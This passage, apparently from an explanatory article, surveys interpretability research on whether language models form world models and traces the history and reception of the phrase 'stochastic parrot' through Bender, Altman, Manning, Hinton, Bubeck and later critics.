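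In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reexamined the Manhattan result by looking at the random-walk model's internal workings instead of judging it by its routes. They could reliably read off the taxi's position for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that position to a different intersection, the model's next move suited the new location in 93% of 200 test cases, and never did so without the edit. So this model had an accurate map, but it could lose track of the taxi's position. The internal codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and when a ride has gone on for a long time and is still far from its goal, the signal for the current position weakens and the code for a wrong intersection can take over. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised success on detours only from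 63.1% to 71.9%. For the shortest-route model, which had the most impressive routes, the same method could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections, so the earlier criticism still holds for that model.

A second dispute concerns physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't include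 distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to the setup. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for nearby positions, and it did so poorly. Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. Given a long record of past positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit, much as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

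This result shows that a Transformer can learn the forces. It gives less support to the idea that a model will learn them just by getting good at prediction, because the researchers chose the short record knowing that Newton's laws depend only on the present state. An ellipse is also a model of the world, and a good one for predicting orbits, but it can't be used to answer questions about force. A yes-or-no answer to whether a language model has "a world model" leaves out this kind of difference.

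### Tracing a chatbot's computation

All of these models were small or specialized. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that mostly correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

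When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active inside the model and led it to answer "Austin". When they replaced those features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, rather than completing a memorized sentence.

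Their work on rhyme tests the stitching claim more directly. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a "green" feature, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "green". This shows that a model that outputs one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead and fit the words in between to it.

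The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are drawn from that quarter. The substitute network doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the method doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. Anthropic describes the work as revealing part of what happens inside the model. Suppressing and adding features gives good evidence that the mechanisms in these examples are real, but not that most of Claude's output comes from similar mechanisms. Planning a rhyme is also not the same as intending to tell someone something.

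### A model of the reader

Chatbots often adjust their answers to the person asking, which might only mean that certain words in a question make certain words in the answer more likely. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) tested whether a chat model also forms a representation of the user. The researchers trained probes on the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model during conversations with simulated users of known age, gender, education and economic status. The probes could read these attributes from the activity, and changing the activity along directions the probes identified changed the answers.

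They then built a dashboard that showed people the chatbot's current estimate of them and, in one version, let them correct it. The estimates started at "unknown" and were supposed to improve as the conversation went on. They did for men but improved little for women, and the system often got women's gender and education wrong. This evidence is awkward for both camps because it shows that the chatbot has a model of the user that affects its output, and that this model has the skew the parrots paper warned about.

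The finding also addresses only part of the claim. Bender and colleagues wrote about the reader's state of mind, which includes what the reader believes, knows or wants, but not the reader's age or education. A system could sort its users into rough social types without tracking what any of them has understood so far.

### Is correct output correct by chance?

Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd that a language model's correct output is correct "just by chance", and compared asking a model a question to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that shows a random stock answer when shaken. She thought supplying a model with retrieved documents would not help much, since "paper mache of good data is still paper mache", as The Student Life reported.

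Unlike the toy's answer, a language model's output is connected to the question, and the difference is measurable. Training almost eliminated the Othello model's illegal moves, which luck cannot explain. Mathematics provides similar evidence for language models proper. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* cites their expert-level work in contest and research mathematics, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a system has an even chance of getting each one right. The whole proof would be correct about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Systems that search for proofs do make many attempts and discard the failures, so luck plays some part in which attempt succeeds, but they could not make enough attempts to overcome those odds.

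Bender may have meant the narrower claim that next-token training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so that truth is a by-product. That describes base models better than current ones, whose training also rewards correct answers. Even as a by-product, correctness follows a pattern. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude declined by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names switched this default off. When they artificially activated those features for an invented name, Claude made up facts about the person. Something similar seems to happen without this intervention when a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person. Such errors are fluent and hard for a reader to spot, which was Bender's practical concern, but unlike a Magic 8 ball's errors, they are more likely on some questions than on others.

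## How the phrase spread and who accepted or rejected it

### From a title to a common label

When Bender and her co-authors wrote their paper in late 2020, few people used language models to produce text for others to read. Developers mostly built them into larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, one component proposed several sentences that might match a recording, and a language model ranked them by how closely they resembled its training text. In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that she and her co-authors felt "kind of on thin ice" with the passage about parrots, because it warned about a use that had barely begun.

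OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. The dispute at Google had already made the paper famous, and its title gave people a short name for the kind of system they were trying out. By 2025 other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times, Bill Gates had mentioned the parrot, and companies and products had taken their names from it.

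"Stochastic parrot" won one of the American Dialect Society's word-of-the-year votes for 2023 and lost another, according to the society's published results (American Dialect Society, 2024). Other accounts differ on whether it won or was only a nominee. It won a category for AI-related words that the society had added that year. "ChatGPT" led the first round by 111 votes to 106, but "stochastic parrot" won the runoff by 147 to 130. It was also one of nine nominees for the overall Word of the Year, but went out in the second round with 52 votes. The overall winner was "enshittification", a word for the decline of online platforms. Just over 300 people attended, and the society says its members vote in fun, so the win shows that people who follow new words had noticed the phrase, but not that the public was using it.

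The society defined a stochastic parrot as a "large language model that can generate plausible synthetic text without having any understanding". This definition omits carbon emissions, training data and accountability, which fill most of the paper. It also replaces the paper's "reference to meaning" with the broader and vaguer "understanding". Other writers treated the phrase as interchangeable with the older put-down "fancy auto-complete". Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power*, for instance, uses both for the same description of chatbots, which it calls deeply misleading.

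### Altman's tweet

On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York magazine profile of Bender, Weil (2023) reported that technology executives loved the phrase and programmers identified with it.

Altman's joke could mean that people only string likely words together, or that stringing likely words together is enough to produce everything people do with language. Bender took it the first way, as lowering people to the level of the parrot. She told Weil that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they take themselves as the point of comparison and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". In the interview with Costello and colleagues, she added that lowering people in this way lets Altman make bigger claims about his products.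 The tweet helped prompt her paper "Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of AI".

Bender also had a factual reply. She told the radio station WHYY, for *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities of human speech*, that people do pick up phrases from one another and reuse them, but they do so "because they're meaningful to us" and because they want to convey something. The philosopher Robert Farrow, interviewing her in 2024, mentioned a former professor who had joked that he too thinks one word after the next, and asked how anyone could be sure people work differently when nobody fully understands human thought. Bender answered that people who know a language always experience form and meaning together. When they hear words, she said, they immediately start guessing what the speaker was trying to convey.

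That is a good answer to anyone who thinks people have only the form of language and not its meaning. It doesn't rule out that the brain also predicts words, because a speaker can mean something and still produce language by prediction. Whether the comparison insults people is also a separate question from whether it is accurate. Altman offered no evidence about how people produce language.

### Manning's broader definition of meaning

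Christopher Manning, a computational linguist who directed Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, rejected the premise behind the phrase, Bender's view that a word has meaning because speakers use it to convey something about a world outside language. He told Weil that this was a "standard 20th-century philosophy-of-language position", and that it was narrow, though not completely invalid. He favoured distributional semantics, which treats the meaning of a word as a description of the contexts where it appears. On this view, the meaning of "coconut" includes the fact that the word appears near "palm", "milk" and "crack open", and that it can replace "walnut" in some sentences but not in others.

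A language model learns a great deal about such contexts. The phrase "without any reference to meaning" is false of almost any competent language model if Manning's definition is right, but true of any model that learned from text alone if Bender's is. No experiment on a model can show which definition is right. Manning didn't press his very hard, and when Weil asked him how he defined meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

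Some of Bender and Manning's other disagreements are easier to test. In July 2022, they appeared together on a panel at a computational linguistics conference. Bender said that children learn language through their relationships with the people who care for them. Manning said that children's learning is "self-supervised", meaning that the learner gets its corrections from the data itself, as a language model does. They also disagreed about how much gestures and facial expressions add to a conversation. Manning thought the extra information was "marginal".

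In Weil's account, Bender and Manning disagreed most deeply about why anyone should build these systems. Bender wanted tools useful to people and thought the field put too much effort into autonomous machines. Manning did not want to slow development and doubted that anyone could. Weil pointed out that Manning was a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI, while Bender had no financial stake. Manning's investments are a reason to check his policy arguments carefully, but they have no bearing on whether context is enough for meaning.

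### Hinton's argument from prediction

Geoffrey Hinton has made the most influential case that language models do understand, arguing that training them to predict well forces them to. In the most quoted version, he was responding to the word "autocomplete" and did not mention parrots. "People say, It's just glorified autocomplete," he told the New Yorker (Rothman 2023, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*). He replied that to predict the next word really well, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way."

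Hinton mentioned the phrase in June 2024, in an oral history recorded for the University of Edinburgh by Galanos and Hinton (2024). He recalled that many people had dismissed the danger of AI taking over as science fiction, saying the models "were just stochastic parrots and didn't understand anything". He called this view "deeply wrong" and blamed it on supporters of good old-fashioned AI, a tradition that builds systems out of explicit symbols and rules. That describes Bender only in part. She has spent much of her career writing grammars for computers, but the argument she made with Koller applies to any system that learns from form alone, and doesn't favour rules over neural networks.

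Hinton's conviction grew partly out of using ChatGPT. He wrote "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton had made up the line, so ChatGPT probably wasn't repeating someone else's explanation, although his hint about the space helped.

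To explain how prediction could lead to understanding, Hinton describes a tiny language model he built in 1985. According to Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, it had about 1,000 adjustable weights, learned from 100 examples, and predicted the next word in strings of three words. Each word's features started with random values. The model combined the features of the words it was given to predict the features of the next one. When the prediction was wrong, training adjusted both the features and the way they combined.

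Words used in similar ways end up with similar features. If a model of this kind has learned that "meat" follows "lions eat", and other strings have given "lions" and "tigers" nearly the same features, it can predict "meat" after "tigers eat" without having received that string. According to the abstract for Hinton's 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, the 1985 model stored no sentences but still completed some it had not seen. Old-fashioned autocomplete, by contrast, predicts "chips" after "fish and" because it has counted how often the three words occur together.

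Hinton thinks the 1985 model reconciled two theories of meaning. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features, such as large, carnivorous and feline for "tiger". In the other, it is the word's relations to other words. The model worked out the features from the relations. He regards today's large models as its descendants. They turn words into features that predict the features of the next word, and he said of this process, "that is understanding".

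This is a strong reply to the idea that models stitch together stored sequences, but a weaker one to the octopus argument, because every feature the model learned came from relations among words. Calling the process "understanding" is also a choice of definition, like Manning's. Readers who accept that definition can conclude that language models understand without the claim that predicting well requires understanding, but for everyone else the argument depends entirely on that claim.

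In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) argued that Hinton had overlooked how much people can do by association alone. Gelman wrote that he often works like a chatbot himself. In research meetings, someone describes a problem, it reminds him of another one, and he offers whatever comes to mind. This is often useful, although his understanding at that moment is shallow. At other times he has to stop, concentrate and reason step by step, which feels like a different activity. He wasn't arguing that computers cannot think.

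A reader of Gelman's blog objected that Hinton gives no reason to believe that understanding is the only way to predict well. A sceptic could equally argue that ChatGPT predicts very well without understanding, so there must be another way. The reader admitted that this argument is no better supported than Hinton's. Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter defended part of Hinton's view in the same discussion. He argued that good conversation requires some model of the situation, because a system that could not keep track of who did what to whom would get pronouns wrong and give senseless answers. He also suggested that Gelman's quick associations draw on years of slow reasoning, which makes them a doubtful example of success without understanding.

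Hinton can also answer that text includes what people wrote after they stopped to think. Someone who predicts by loose association will do badly on the next line of a careful proof. But this answer works only if "really good" is an extremely demanding standard. The argument then applies to an ideal predictor and leaves open how close any real model has come. The Othello experiments show that prediction can produce a model of the world, as Hinton says, but the Manhattan experiments show that high scores don't guarantee one.

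His complaint about double standards is harder to dismiss. In the oral history, he said that when he was a student in the 1970s, AI researchers took it as proof of understanding if a simulated robot could follow an instruction to move a block into a box. People who now deny that neural networks understand, he said, would reject such evidence as mere statistical correlation, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding". The earlier researchers may have been too easily impressed, but a critic who thinks so should say what evidence would be enough.

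### The debate between Bender and Bubeck

On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in California held a public debate on whether language models understand or only mimic their training data. Bender argued that they only mimic it. Her opponent was Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had led a Microsoft paper about GPT-4 called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence".

According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender repeated her arguments that models learn only from the form of words and that readers supply the meaning. She also called machine understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and said that companies must not hide the data needed to check it. Without that data, an apparent test of reasoning may only measure how closely a system models its training text.

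Her strongest point is her demand for open data, because the researchers who tested GPT-4 on combinations of skills could only estimate which combinations were new to it. Their results are still evidence against the idea that a model's success only ever reflects its training text.

Bubeck said that benchmarks show rapid progress but not understanding, which people can judge only by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go. "Understanding is in the eye of the beholder," he said. The parrots paper had used almost the same words as a warning about coherence. Bender thinks readers are badly placed to make the judgment that Bubeck left to them.

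He also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped them understand something, rather than whether the chatbot itself understands. That is a sensible way to decide whether to use one, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot understands, since a textbook can help a student without understanding anything. By the end he had moderated his position somewhat, saying that the models were both parrot and spark and that the balance was shifting. Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in schools, healthcare and the courts, where she considered it worse than nothing. There is no audience vote or winner in the museum's account.

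### Bender's later account of the phrase

Costello, one of Bender's interviewers in 2024, asked her whether she saw herself as a pirate queen whose parrot was out in the world doing its work, or as an ornithologist trying to get an invasive species back into its cage. She chose the pirate queen but complained about what had happened to the parrot.

One complaint was that the title and its emoji made people think of the animal, and real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". Bender now thinks the verb is a better source for the metaphor, since "to parrot" means to repeat without understanding. When Costello objected that models produce new text, she said that "stochastic" already covers this, because the repetition is random and not word for word. This makes the phrase easier to defend but less informative, because if any new combination of familiar words counts as parroting,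 a model's new sentences can never be evidence against the claim.

She also applied the phrase only to language models, and only when they generate text. It therefore doesn't cover a program that recognizes tumours in scans. It also doesn't cover a language model that helps to transcribe speech, because the information then comes from the person speaking, whereas there is no such person when the model writes an answer by itself.

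Bender denied that the phrase was an insult. She said that people deeply invested in AI took it as one, and that others then began to use it against people. She called it "just a description" of a language model, but dehumanizing when applied to a person. She also said that critics take the phrase to mean that a model has no inner life, and that the authors did mean this. That goes further than the paper's 2021 definition, which describes how a model combines words and doesn't mention an inner life. A system could refer to things outside text without feeling anything, so people who use the phrase in Bender's later sense are making a claim about minds that neither her argument about form nor the experiments on world models can establish.

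### The split among critics in 2026

Some writers who share Bender's worries still stand by the paper. The science writer John Horgan, who works at a technical college where she gave a talk, calls it "prescient" in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*. Others now see the phrase as a burden. In late 2025, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in "The left is missing out on AI" that the idea behind "stochastic parrots" had become the starting point for much of the intellectual left. Because of it, he wrote, "fundamental questions about AI's capabilities, now and in the future, are considered settled". He conceded that calling AI autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023. Kelsey Piper has also criticized the label for ignoring post-training.

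*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), Eryk Salvaggio's reply to Kagan-Kans, accepted that the systems were improving. Developers now build agents, which are language models that write and run code, revise it until it works, and check one another's output. Salvaggio wrote that the parrot metaphor still applies ("the frame holds") and called such a system a "stochastic flock". He argued that combining many models makes their mistakes harder to trace and responsibility for them less clear. One of his examples is a household budget program that works for the single man who had it made but causes overdraft fees for a single mother, because it contains a number that fits only his life.

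Within months Salvaggio had dropped the flock metaphor, for reasons he gives in *On Flocks*. He had defended the parrot metaphor to a room of people in San Francisco who design agents, and found that once people hear the phrase, "they often just stop listening". He announced on Bluesky that he was stepping back from it as a description of agents, though he still didn't disagree with the original. Bender replied that the hostility to this particular metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny" and asked him to consider the privilege that allowed him to walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny. He and Bender had already disagreed about whether to keep the term "AI", and when she later questioned his article line by line, he could no longer tell where their views differed.

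Kagan-Kans fears that people who accept the phrase stop paying attention to what AI can do, while in Salvaggio's story, people who reject it stop paying attention to AI's critics. Salvaggio's story is his impression of one room. Kagan-Kans's charge is about the beliefs of a whole political camp, so establishing it would take a survey. The charge is still plausible, because people can easily go from "it has no idea what it is talking about" to "it can't be much use."

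Salvaggio answers that serious criticism never depended on AI being useless. That is true of the arguments about energy, biased data and accountability, which apply more strongly to a product that millions of people find useful. But "never" is too strong. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment fails when a request is new enough, and Bender has compared a chatbot to a Magic 8 ball. Those are claims about what the systems can do, and better systems can prove them wrong. By October 2026 Salvaggio had settled on his own reading of "stochastic parrot" as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. His reading leaves out world models and doesn't predict which tasks a system will fail.
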